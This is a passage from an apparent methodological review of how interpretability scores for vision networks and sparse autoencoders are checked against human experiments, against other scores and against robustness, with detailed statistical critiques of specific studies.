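The correlation for whole networks was even higher, at 0.98, but it covers 14 experimental conditions because the 2023 study had tested two of its nine networks in several settings. If those settings include the harder trials, part of the correlation comes from differences in trial difficulty, and that part is little evidence that the score can tell networks apart.

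### Choosing units by score before testing people

Zimmermann and colleagues then computed the MIS for all the units of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 that nobody had tested, and picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units in each network to show to people. The highest averaged 0.99 in both networks, and the lowest averaged 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in ResNet-50. A new group of 236 participants did the two-image task on these units. Human performance was best on the high-scoring units, worst on the low-scoring ones, and in between on the randomly chosen units from the 2023 study. The human scores were also close to the predicted values.

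Choosing units by their MIS and then testing people on them is a stronger test than a correlation with existing data for two reasons. The researchers committed to a prediction before they had any answers, so they couldn't adjust the score to fit. They also tested the units where the score was most likely to be wrong. Suppose one unit in 200 gets an excellent MIS for a bad reason, such as a border that appears around all its top-activating images. A random sample of 84 units would probably contain none of them, but the 42 highest-scoring units out of several thousand could contain many, and the flaw would have been obvious if people had failed on those units.

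Zimmermann and colleagues call the experiment a causal intervention, but they changed which units people saw, not the units themselves. The new data had a correlation of 0.85 with the MIS. This is hard to compare with the earlier 0.80 because testing only the extremes tends to raise a correlation. The experiment also can't show whether the MIS ranks two good units correctly.

Using a score instead of human participants, researchers compared more than 70 million units from 835 networks. They estimated that the same comparison with people would have cost over a billion dollars. Average scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. A first comparison found no systematic difference between a layer's own units and SAE entries.

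An untrained ResNet-50 scored above 0.5, apparently because many of its units respond to colour. Its average score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training images, then fell for the rest of training. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns simple detectors that people recognise easily and later replaces them with more complex ones.

### Right answers by elimination

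A participant may be able to solve the two-image task by working out what a unit doesn't respond to. In an example from *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), one of the new pictures shows corn. The weakly activating references show that the unit isn't a corn detector, so the participant can correctly choose the other picture without knowing what the unit detects.

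To measure the effect, they repeated the task for two of the 2023 networks but replaced the strongly activating references with pictures from the middle of the unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. These pictures carry almost no information about the unit, so people should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

The 2023 study reported 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Colin and colleagues subtract the baselines and conclude that the ranking reverses, because ResNet-50 is 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 about 26. Another reasonable correction is to divide each gain by the maximum possible gain over the baseline. This gives 57.5% of a possible 40 points for ResNet-50 and 56.9% of a possible 46.4 for ViT-B/32, which is practically a tie. Under either correction, the original three-point lead is no evidence that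 people understand ResNet-50 better.

### Pointing at a feature and naming it

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two pictures with two new tasks. In both, the participant sees a synthetic image that activates a feature, nine of the photographs that activate it most, and a heatmap of where it responds in each photograph. One task measures localizability by having the participant click where they expect the feature to respond in a new picture. The other measures semanticity, the researchers' term for how well people can name the feature, by having the participant describe it in a few words and rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

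They score a click by comparing it with the new picture's heatmap. Let *p* be the share of the map with lower values than the clicked spot, and let *m* be the share with lower values than the map's average. The localizability score is

0.5 × *p*/*m* if *p* is below *m*, and 0.5 + 0.5 × (*p* − *m*)/(1 − *m*) otherwise.

A click scores 0.5 on a spot of average strength and 1 on the strongest spot. If 80% of a map lies below its average, as it might for a small, focused feature, a click on a spot stronger than 95% of the map scores 0.875.

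Colin and colleagues describe 0.5 as the chance level, but random clicking gives an average of 0.75 − 0.5*m*. This is 0.5 if *m* is 0.5 and 0.35 if *m* is 0.8, so the scale somewhat penalises focused features. People also don't click at random. Many would click the main object whatever the feature, and the features in this study probably often lie on that object, because they were the ones that mattered most for classifying the picture. Showing people uninformative explanations, as in the two-image control, would reveal how well this strategy works.

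Descriptions get two scores. Plausibility is the average CLIP similarity between the description and the parts of the nine photographs where the feature responds most. A description paired with the wrong feature's photographs has a plausibility of about 0.19. Agreement is the similarity, measured with a language model, between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

The researchers applied both tasks to SAE entries from six vision transformers. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B were trained on labelled pictures. The other four are foundation models, trained on very large collections for general use. DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on pictures alone, and CLIP and SigLIP on pictures with text. For each of 559 ImageNet pictures, the study used the three entries that contributed most to each network's classification, which gave 545 to 1,305 different entries per network. The analysis covers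 about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

| Network | Localizability | Localizability with a second heatmap method | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 0.803 | 0.692 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 0.860 | 0.738 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 0.710 | 0.649 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 0.796 | 0.724 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 0.797 | 0.722 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
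| SigLIP | 0.714 | 0.578 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the supervised network of the same size, on localizability, plausibility and agreement. This result looks solid for DINOv2 and SigLIP but less secure for DINOv3 and CLIP. ViT-B leads the latter two by about 6 points on localizability, only slightly more than its lead over ViT-S, the other supervised network. Scoring the same clicks against heatmaps from a second method reduced the lead over DINOv3 to 1.4 points. The test pictures may also favour supervised networks, because they and the choice of entries come from ImageNet classification.

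The order didn't depend much on the SAEs. Colin and colleagues trained a second SAE for each network and kept only the entries that reappeared in it (50% to 84% of them). Localizability changed by at most 0.033, and both supervised networks still ranked highest. Plausibility didn't depend much on using CLIP as the judge, either. With each of six other judges, ViT-B ranked first and SigLIP last among the five networks of ViT-B's size.

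People's confidence was a poor guide to how well they did. Their average confidence was highest for DINOv2, which came last on localizability and agreement. This is a reason to be cautious about studies, such as the one on the C²-score, that ask people how interpretable a feature seems.

### What six networks can show

Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between any of their three measures and ImageNet accuracy. The rank correlations were −0.48 for localizability, −0.60 for plausibility and −0.48 for agreement. They conclude that interpretability and performance are largely independent.

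With six networks, however, a rank correlation without ties has to reach about 0.89 in either direction to be significant at the usual 5% level. Six networks can be ranked in 720 orders. If two rankings are unrelated, each order is equally likely, and 24 of them give a correlation of at least 0.886 in either direction, a probability of 0.033. For the next lower possible value, 0.829, the probability is 0.058. A correlation of −0.60 is therefore compatible with no relationship and also with a strong trade-off.

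The results hint at a trade-off. All three correlations with accuracy are negative, as are the three with performance on a segmentation benchmark, which range from −0.54 to −0.77. The MIS comparison of single units in 835 networks also found a negative relationship. This is only tentative evidence, especially because the three measures tend to rise and fall together across the six networks, but it is a reason not to treat independence as established.

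The same threshold applies to the two properties that did seem to predict interpretability. One is locality, or how far a feature's response concentrates in a small part of the picture. Its correlations with localizability (0.91) and plausibility (0.99) were above the threshold, but its correlation with agreement (0.82) was not. The link may be because a response confined to, say, a dog's ear gives people something definite to point at and name. The other property is whether a network agrees with people about broad similarities, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. On one dataset, its correlations with the three measures were 0.84 to 0.85. Colin and colleagues call these significant using an approximation that is unreliable for such a small sample, but by the exact count they are just below the threshold. They also computed more than 30 such correlations, so one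 or two would probably pass by chance.

### Networks tuned to human similarity judgements

Measuring a network before and after changing it gives better evidence about causes than comparing six different networks. In *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) used the clicking task on DINOv2, DINOv3 and a version of DINOv2 that other researchers had fine-tuned to match people's judgements of which pictures look alike. After quality checks, they analysed answers from 119 people.

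| Network | Agreement with human similarity judgements | ImageNet accuracy | Localizability |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 86.8% | 84% | 71.2% |
| DINOv3 | 87.8% | 83.9% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuned DINOv2 | 95.5% | 77% | 86.8% |

The fine-tuned network scored significantly higher than the other two, though it lost 7 points of accuracy. Its features also responded to smaller areas of the picture, which may be why people found them easier to locate.

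This seems to conflict with a later result from the same researchers. *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) reports that agreement with people about fine visual differences doesn't predict interpretability across networks, while agreement about broad categories correlates with it more strongly. But the judgements used for fine-tuning were about fine differences. The likely explanation is that ordinary networks barely differ in how well they agree with people about these differences. DINOv2 and DINOv3 are only one point apart, so comparing such networks can't show what happens when agreement rises by nine points.

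Fine-tuning also changes many things at once, so a useful control would be to fine-tune DINOv2 on the same pictures with shuffled judgements. If localizability rose just as much, the human judgements wouldn't be the cause.

### Matching features between two networks

People can also check whether two features represent the same thing. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score for how well the entries of one network's SAE correspond to those of another's. Part of the score comes from training a probe on a few entries from the first network and applying it to the corresponding entries from the second. If the entries represent the same concepts, the probe should still work.

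Eight volunteers, all colleagues or relatives of the researchers, helped validate the score by comparing images. In each trial, they saw the top-activating images for an entry from one network and two sets of images from the other network, one for the corresponding entry and one for a random entry. They picked the set that looked more similar to the first network's images. The volunteers completed 2,063 trials in three conditions.

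| Condition | Accuracy of the probe on the second network | Corresponding entry chosen |
|---|---|---|
| SAEs trained separately (control) | Not used for selection | 51.7% |
| Linked SAEs, low alignment | Below 20% | 58.6% |
| Linked SAEs, high alignment | Above 90% | 66.5% |

In every condition, the probe had to be at least 90% accurate on the first network. The control came out near 50%, as expected, since nothing makes the entries of separately trained SAEs correspond. People chose the corresponding entry significantly more often for high-alignment pairs than for low-alignment ones, with odds 1.5 times higher after adjusting for differences between people and between features.

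As in the MIS follow-up, the researchers picked the entries by score before anyone judged them, and they compared entries with extreme scores. Human judgements agreed with the scores, but only modestly. If people either see the match or guess, a rate of 66.5% means they saw it in only about a third of the trials, even for pairs with excellent scores. Dhimoila and colleagues acknowledge that the study doesn't validate every part of their score.

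### Designing a study

The choice of task determines what counts as success, and people can do well on every task in use without fully understanding the feature.

| Task | Result of guessing | How people can succeed without understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between two pictures | 50% | Rule out the picture that doesn't fit |
| Click on the feature | 0.5 or lower | Click on the main object |
| Describe the feature | About 0.19 plausibility | Name the main object |
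| Choose the more similar set | 50% | Compare colours or backgrounds |
| Rate how clear the feature is | No fixed level | Give a high rating regardless |

Ratings are the easiest human judgements to collect but the hardest to check. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) had four people and two AI models rate 100 SAE features from 1 to 4 using generated images, without knowing which method had produced them. The raters also wrote descriptions, which were compared for similarity. Hiding the method was a good precaution, and the descriptions provide some check on the ratings. But the AI models' ratings can't substitute for human understanding until someone has compared them with what people can do.

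The difficulty of a two-image task depends as much on the wrong picture as on the right one. If a striped sofa is shown next to a white plate, people can use almost any difference between them to choose correctly. Two pictures of the same sofa, one striped and one plain, would force people to notice the stripes. The edited bird pairs that Klotz and colleagues made would suit this kind of test. Taking the new pictures from less extreme parts of the unit's range also makes the task harder, and tests whether people understand the unit's ordinary behaviour.

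Researchers also have to divide a limited number of responses between features and repetitions. In the 2023 study, 63 people per network did 40 trials each, which gave 30 responses for each of 84 units. This design is reasonable for checking a score unit by unit, because repetition raises the maximum possible correlation. To compare whole networks, it's better to test more features. But when Colin and colleagues simulated smaller studies using the responses for 80 units of DINOv2, 30 units with full data gave a steadier average (standard deviation 0.014) than all 80 units with three responses each to a single picture (0.028).

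The volunteers in Dhimoila and colleagues' study also differed much less than the features did, with standard deviations of 0.20 between people and 1.57 between features on the scale of the study's statistical model. Eight people may therefore be enough for a task this simple, provided they see many features. But these eight were colleagues and relatives, so their results can't show how patients or radiologists would perform.

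Online participants are often careless. Zimmermann and colleagues collected 133,310 responses for the 2023 study and used 76,000. They required experienced workers, added five trials with obvious answers, and rejected anyone who missed more than one, finished in under 135 seconds, or chose the picture in the same position more than 90% of the time. Colin and colleagues required participants to answer all four of their obvious trials correctly. Such rules are safest when they rely on trials that don't count towards the results, because excluding people for poor answers on the real trials would remove those who found the features hard to understand and so inflate the scores.

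### Predicting without understanding

The main objection to these experiments is that people may predict a feature's response without understanding the feature. The success of the MIS supports this objection, because the score accounts for nearly all the predictable differences between units in the human data, yet it relies on DreamSim, which only compares how pictures look and has no information about what a unit represents. Participants may likewise match the new picture to the set it resembles without recognising what the pictures have in common.

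One reply is that nobody has a better definition, and Klindt and colleagues doubt that any list of necessary and sufficient conditions could provide one. Also, if an understanding never improved anyone's predictions, it would be hard to tell from a feeling of understanding, and the confident answers about DINOv2 show how unreliable that feeling can be.

Asking people to name features gives some independent support, since they can't describe a feature just by matching pictures. Across Colin and colleagues' six networks, localizability correlated with plausibility at 0.84 and with agreement at 0.82. Networks whose features people can locate therefore tend to have features people can describe, but six networks is a small sample, and naming the main object could raise both description scores.

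The objection is strongest for easy trials and weakens as the wrong answer becomes more like the right one. People who can't predict a feature even from extreme pictures almost certainly don't understand it, but those who can may have noticed only a general resemblance. Someone who reliably picks the right bird from pairs that differ only in the pattern on the belly must have noticed the pattern, even if they can't describe it.

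## Agreement between scores and with other properties of the model

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often check a new score against existing measures. Two scores of the same property should rank networks or features similarly. A score should also add information to simpler measurements such as accuracy or sparsity, which it doesn't if it rises and falls exactly with one of them. Psychologists call these requirements convergent and discriminant validity, and use them to test questionnaires, which also lack a reference target.

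### What a correlation between two scores can show

Noise limits how well two scores can agree, just as it limits a score's agreement with human answers. If repeated runs of one score correlate at 0.6 and repeated runs of another correlate at 0.7, the correlation between the two scores can't be expected to exceed √(0.6 × 0.7), or about 0.65. So a low correlation may mean only that the scores are noisy.

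Two scores can also agree because both depend on something else. Suppose they have a correlation of 0.6 with each other, and each has a correlation of 0.75 with sparsity. The partial correlation estimates what would remain if every SAE were equally sparse:

(0.6 − 0.75 × 0.75) / (1 − 0.75²) = 0.09.

Nearly all of the agreement came from sparsity.

Accuracy is harder to rule out as a confound, since accurate networks might really be easier or harder to understand. Colin and colleagues found no significant link between accuracy and ease of understanding, but they tested only six networks. Cases where accuracy stays the same but the score should change, such as the rotated AlexNet, help separate the two.

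*Beyond Accuracy* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) scores sets of text descriptions that CLIP can use to classify pictures. Each picture is represented by a list of its similarities to each description in a set. The score is the share of each picture's nearest neighbours according to these lists that are also its neighbours according to DINOv2. If four of the ten nearest pictures are the same, the score is 0.4. Descriptions padded with random phrases or characters gave about the same accuracy as sensible ones, but much lower scores.

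Lin and colleagues' evidence that the score doesn't just repeat accuracy is weaker than it looks, because they removed the category names from the descriptions before computing the score but evidently left them in when measuring accuracy. A description such as "cardinal" followed by gibberish can classify well because of the word "cardinal". A fairer test would leave the names out of both measurements.

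### The Autointerpretability Score for images

The most direct test of agreement between scores for image SAEs comes from Chiaburu and colleagues. They adapted the Autointerpretability Score (AIS), which other researchers had developed for language models, and compared it with six existing measures. The idea is that if an entry has a clear meaning, a language model should be able to work it out from examples and then predict the entry's activations elsewhere. The procedure has five steps:

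1. Train an SAE on the network's patch activations.
2. Divide each picture into a 4 by 4 grid, and have LLaVA, a model that describes pictures, write a caption for each square.
3. Find the ten pictures that activate an entry most. Give Gemma, a language model, the captions from five of them with the entry's activation in each square, on a scale from 0 to 10, and ask which concept the entry responds to.
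4. Give Gemma its own explanation and the captions from the other five pictures and five random ones, and ask it to predict the activation in each square.
5. Compute the correlation between the predicted and actual activations over all 160 squares.

The SAE's score is the average over about 200 entries. Gemma explained one entry as green vegetation, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.76 with the actual values. But a square of cloudy sky had activated that entry as strongly as a leaf, so an explanation can have a high AIS without covering everything that activates the entry.

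As a negative control, Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions among the squares. The average fell from 0.35 to −0.01, so the score depends on which caption is paired with which square. They didn't run the procedure on an untrained network or SAE, the control on which similar scores for language models did poorly.

The score also depends on the language model. For the same SAE, six versions of Gemma gave average scores from 0.20 to 0.35, although the larger versions mostly agreed with one another. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that a low score may reflect a weak language model or a vague caption. The score may also be too high for broad explanations, because half the pictures in step 4 are top-activating ones. Oikarinen and colleagues found that with that many in the sample, correlation is no longer lower for overly general labels.

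### A survey on two features

Chiaburu and colleagues then gave people the same task they had given Gemma. They chose two entries from an SAE trained on bird photographs, one that responds to branches and one to water. Participants saw five pictures with the activation written on each square, described the concept, and predicted the activations in ten other pictures. The researchers reduced the activation scale to three levels to make the task manageable, but it still took 25 minutes on average.

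Gemma's predictions and people's predictions were each scored on how well they matched the truth for each of 20 pictures. Six of the pictures didn't activate the entry at all, so no correlation could be calculated for them. Across the other 14, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.62.

Fisher's transformation shows how uncertain that figure is. Estimates of a correlation have a lopsided distribution, but

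*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*))

is roughly normal, with a standard deviation of 1/√(*n* − 3). Here *r* is 0.62 and *n* is 14, so *z* is 0.725 and its standard deviation is 1/√11, or 0.302. The 95% interval for *z* is 0.725 ± 1.96 × 0.302, which runs from 0.134 to 1.316. Converted back, this is a correlation between 0.13 and 0.87, so the relationship could be very weak or very strong. (The paper gives the same interval. Its p-value of 0.024 fits 13 pictures, and 14 would give 0.018.)

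Even this interval is probably too narrow, because the formula assumes 14 independent observations and the pictures illustrate only two features. The survey also tests whether Gemma and people have trouble with the same pictures, but the score is used to find out which features are hard to understand. Gemma and the participants both did better on water (0.88 and 0.63) than on branches (0.66 and 0.51), but with two features they would agree on the order half the time by chance. If a study of 50 features also found a correlation of 0.62, the interval would be 0.41 to 0.77, and the study would test whether Gemma and people have trouble with the same features.

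The survey began with 21 people, and the analysis dropped the five whose descriptions of both entries were missing or very vague. Some of those five had presumably failed to understand the features, so excluding them makes the features look easier to understand than they were. Most of the remaining 16 named branches and water, as Gemma had.

### Do the standard measures disagree?

For the main comparison, Chiaburu and colleagues combined three types of SAE, three networks (DINOv2, SigLIP and ViT, a standard vision transformer) and three datasets (birds, 100 ImageNet categories and Caltech 101, a collection of object photographs). They computed the AIS, the Monosemanticity Score, the OOD score, coherence, sparsity and reconstruction quality for each of the 27 combinations. They also computed connectivity, the share of pairs of entries that are active together on at least one picture.

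They counted a correlation of at least 0.6 in either direction as strong. Only three of the 21 pairs of measures reached it: sparsity with the OOD score, sparsity with coherence, and the OOD score with coherence. Of these, only sparsity and the OOD score were related in the expected direction. They conclude that no single reference-free measure is enough to verify that an SAE is interpretable.

These correlations only weakly support that conclusion, though it may well be right. Most of the seven measures are meant to capture different properties. An SAE can reconstruct activations well whether or not its entries make sense, so we shouldn't expect reconstruction quality to track the AIS. The AIS and the Monosemanticity Score are the pair that should agree, since both are supposed to show whether an entry has a clear meaning. Their correlation, calculated from the published averages, is −0.33.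 If the 27 observations were independent, the 95% interval would be −0.63 to 0.05, but the same networks, datasets and SAE types recur throughout, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Averaging the nine combinations for each type of SAE shows where the correlations come from. The matching pursuit SAE picks one entry at a time, 100 times per patch, and subtracts that entry's contribution after each pick.

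| SAE type | Entries active per patch | Reconstruction (R²) | OOD score | Coherence | Monosemanticity Score | AIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 50% | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.040 | 0.26 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.022 | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.006 | 0.35 |

All three strong correlations depend on the basic SAEs. The TopK SAEs have about 24 times as many active entries as the matching pursuit SAEs, but their OOD scores and coherence are nearly the same. Without the basic SAEs, sparsity would have almost no relationship with either measure.

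Something seems to have gone wrong with the basic SAEs. Their coherence is 0.3146 for DINOv2 on all three datasets, and 0.2111 for both ViT and SigLIP on all three. Dictionaries trained on different data shouldn't match to four decimal places. Among 12,288 random vectors (the size of these dictionaries), the highest cosine between any two is typically about 0.29 in DINOv2's 384 dimensions and 0.21 in the other networks' 768. Most likely, the concept vectors barely moved from a shared random start. In that case, a third of the data comes from nearly random directions, and an AIS of 0.26 is possible without learning any concept vectors.

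The TopK SAEs are also unusual because they are hardly sparse. They keep 20% of their 12,288 entries active, so they use about 2,460 entries on every patch to rebuild a list of at most 768 numbers. These results may therefore not apply to SAEs in ordinary use.

The formula for the Monosemanticity Score printed in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* mistakenly divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight, and Chiaburu and colleagues repeat the mistake. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pictures, and an entry is fully active on some of them and inactive on the rest. If the pictures that activate it have an average similarity of 0.8, the score should be 0.8 however many there are. Dividing by the number of pairs gives 0.20 if the entry is active on half the pictures and 0.008 if it is active on a tenth.

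If the code follows the printed formula, the score mostly measures how often entries are active. The results are consistent with this, since the basic SAE scores highest and the matching pursuit SAE lowest in all nine combinations of network and dataset, even though other evidence suggests that sparsity raises the score. The error in the formula could also explain why these scores are so low, and why DINOv2's own units scored slightly higher than SAE entries at all four layers tested.

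These scores are hard to compare because they depend on the images as well as the formula. The scores are highest on the bird photographs for every SAE type and network, presumably because any two birds look fairly alike. Comparing whole images may lower the scores, because these SAEs were trained on patches.

Even a perfect relationship can have a low correlation if it isn't a straight line. The AIS is high for the sparsest SAEs, low for the TopK ones and fairly high for the densest, so its correlation with the share of active entries is only −0.18. Yet the type of SAE accounts for 77% of the variance in the AIS. Connectivity is 1.0 in 23 of the 27 rows, so it could hardly have correlated with anything. One picture is enough to connect two entries, so a high value mostly shows that the dataset is large and the entries are active often.

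A better test would compute both the AIS and the Monosemanticity Score for the same few hundred entries of one well-trained SAE, to show whether they agree about which entries make sense. Both scores give each entry its own value, but the published AIS averages cover only about 200 entries with high average activations, while the Monosemanticity Score averages apparently cover all entries. The data show only that a researcher who picked an SAE type from this table by one measure would often pick a different type by another.

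An earlier study of disagreement has a similar weakness. Biessmann and Refiano (2019), in *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models*, compared three ways of highlighting the pixels that matter to a classifier. They asked 62 people to name the emotion in photographs of angry and happy faces that showed only the most important pixels. As an automatic test, they gave the partly hidden pictures to the classifier. The automatic results didn't rank the three methods consistently and didn't reflect how useful the methods were to people. However, the classifier was right on only 59% of the complete pictures, less than the 61% it would have scored by always answering "happy". Since it was practically guessing, its accuracy on the partly hidden pictures is weak evidence about the quality of any explanation.

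### When two scores share a judge model

Agreement between two scores can also be misleading if they use the same judge model. Suppose each score is the sum of a feature's true quality, a quirk of the judge, and the score's own noise, all independent, with variances across features of 1, 3 and 1. The scores share the quality and the quirk, so their correlation with each other is (1 + 3)/5, or 0.8. But each score's correlation with true quality is only √(1/5), or about 0.45.

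If the second score used another judge with unrelated quirks, the two scores would share only the quality being measured, and their correlation would be 0.2. A researcher can compute both scores with both judges and compare the correlation when the judges match with the correlation when they differ. If the correlation is much lower when they differ, most of the agreement came from using the same judge.

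The Monosemanticity Score and the C²-score are well suited to this test because both normally use DINOv2. Researchers should also compare the rankings from different judges, as Colin and colleagues did for plausibility.

The evaluation can also use the network under study. Besides the comparison with DINOv2, Lin and colleagues propose a score that searches a collection like CLIP's training data for captions similar to a description, then uses CLIP to measure how well those captions fit their pictures. As a program gradually improved the descriptions for two datasets, this score and CLIP's accuracy rose together. Since CLIP produced both numbers, the agreement may reflect what suits CLIP more than what makes a good description.

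To avoid scoring a network with itself, Chiaburu and colleagues use SigLIP to score ViT, ViT to score DINOv2, and DINOv2 to score SigLIP. The average Monosemanticity Scores are 0.051 for ViT, 0.012 for DINOv2 and 0.005 for SigLIP. The gap could come entirely from the use of different scoring networks, so these averages don't show that ViT's features are ten times as coherent as SigLIP's. Scoring all three networks with a fourth would have been safer.

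The AIS has a related weakness, because Gemma both writes the explanations and makes predictions from them. It might write a vague explanation that happens to lead it to the right predictions but would mean little to anyone else. Giving Gemma's explanations to another language model, or to people, would test for this.

Swapping judges can't reveal a flaw that all the judges share. Most were trained on similar collections of web photographs, so the correlation between scores computed with different judges may still be too high.

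### Robustness as an outside check

In *Representation Quality Of Neural Networks Links To Adversarial Attacks and Defences*, Kotyan, Vargas and Matsuki (2019) validated a score against a different property of the network, its robustness to adversarial attacks. These attacks are small changes to a picture that make a classifier get it wrong.

They trained classifiers on every category but one and then showed them pictures from the missing category. A classifier that has never seen a panda might respond with a mixture of "bear" and "zebra". If its features are good, they reasoned, it should give all pandas a similar mixture. Their Davies-Bouldin Metric measures how much the mixtures vary:

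DBM = √((1/*n*) Σ |*z*ⱼ − *G*|²),

where *z*ⱼ is the classifier's output for panda *j* and *G* is the average output. Their Amalgam Metric measures how far the total output differs from that of a classifier that did learn about pandas, ignoring the latter's output for "panda". Low values are good for both metrics.

For each of 12 classifiers and five attacks, Kotyan and colleagues then correlated each metric with the average size of the change that the attack made to a picture. Each correlation covered about ten categories. If larger changes mean a more robust category, the correlations should be negative. All 60 were negative for the Davies-Bouldin Metric, though only 11 had a p-value below 0.05. For the Amalgam Metric, 55 of the 60 were positive, and one reached 0.98, so categories with worse values generally needed larger changes. They treat both sets of correlations as evidence that better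 representations are more robust, but the Amalgam Metric correlations suggest the opposite.

Even with the right signs, the results would support only a link with robustness. The rotated AlexNet is exactly as easy to attack as the original, but far fewer concepts match its units, so robustness can't validate a score of how well units match concepts. A classifier that gives the same output for every picture has a perfect Davies-Bouldin Metric of zero, and no attack can change its answer, but its representation contains no information about the pictures.

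The later version of the work, *Transferability of features for neural networks links to adversarial attacks and defences* (Kotyan, Matsuki and Vargas, 2022), describes the same idea as a test of whether learned features carry over to new categories. This more modest description fits the experiment better than "representation quality" does, and it does not imply anything about whether people can understand the features.

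### Optimising a score directly

Once a score becomes popular, people will design methods to do well on it. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, studied an extreme case of this, using a language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative and explanations that rank the words of a review by importance. One standard metric deletes words, starting with the most important, and averages how far the model's output falls. Another adds words in the same order and averages how far the output still is from its original value. A good ranking should make the first number high and the second low, so they subtracted the second from the first.

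One study searched directly for the ranking with the best score, rather than inventing an explanation method and then scoring it. Its program builds the ranking one word at a time and keeps the 100 best partial rankings at each step. The resulting rankings scored 0.720, compared with 0.649 for LIME, the best of the five established methods tested, and 0.006 for random rankings. The search was also slightly faster than LIME.

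Zhou and Shah found little sign of the problem described by Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Of four other metrics, the optimised rankings came first on one and were competitive on two, while the fourth scored random rankings above every real method. When the researchers planted words that determined the right answer, the optimised rankings identified them about as well as the established methods did.

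Representation-quality scores may be less reliable as training targets than Zhou and Shah's metric. That metric tests how the model responds to changes, so a ranking can score well only if it identifies words that affect the model. The Monosemanticity Score depends instead on a judge model's measure of similarity. An SAE trained to maximise it would be rewarded for entries like the mug feature, and could learn to reproduce DINOv2's similarity judgements regardless of what the classifier does.

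Later work on images has milder cases, such as the archetypal SAE's OOD score and the segmentation score of probes trained on object outlines. The experiment on the fine-tuned DINOv2 was more informative because the clicking task measured something other than the similarity judgements used in training.

Choosing the highest-scoring of many SAEs is also a form of optimisation. If 50 SAEs are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.03, the highest-scoring one will typically be about 0.07 above the average. Recomputing its score on new images removes the part of that lead due to the original images, but doesn't correct any flaw in the score itself.

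An evaluation can guard against such flaws only if it uses information that the method being tested doesn't have. Zhou and Shah compare this with ordinary tests of a classifier, which hide the correct labels from it. People's answers about entries chosen after training also work, as does a planted concept if the SAE's designers don't know which concept it is. Zhou and Shah would go further and judge explanations by whether they make a measurable difference to someone's work, such as by helping a developer notice that a skin-cancer model relies on surgical markings.
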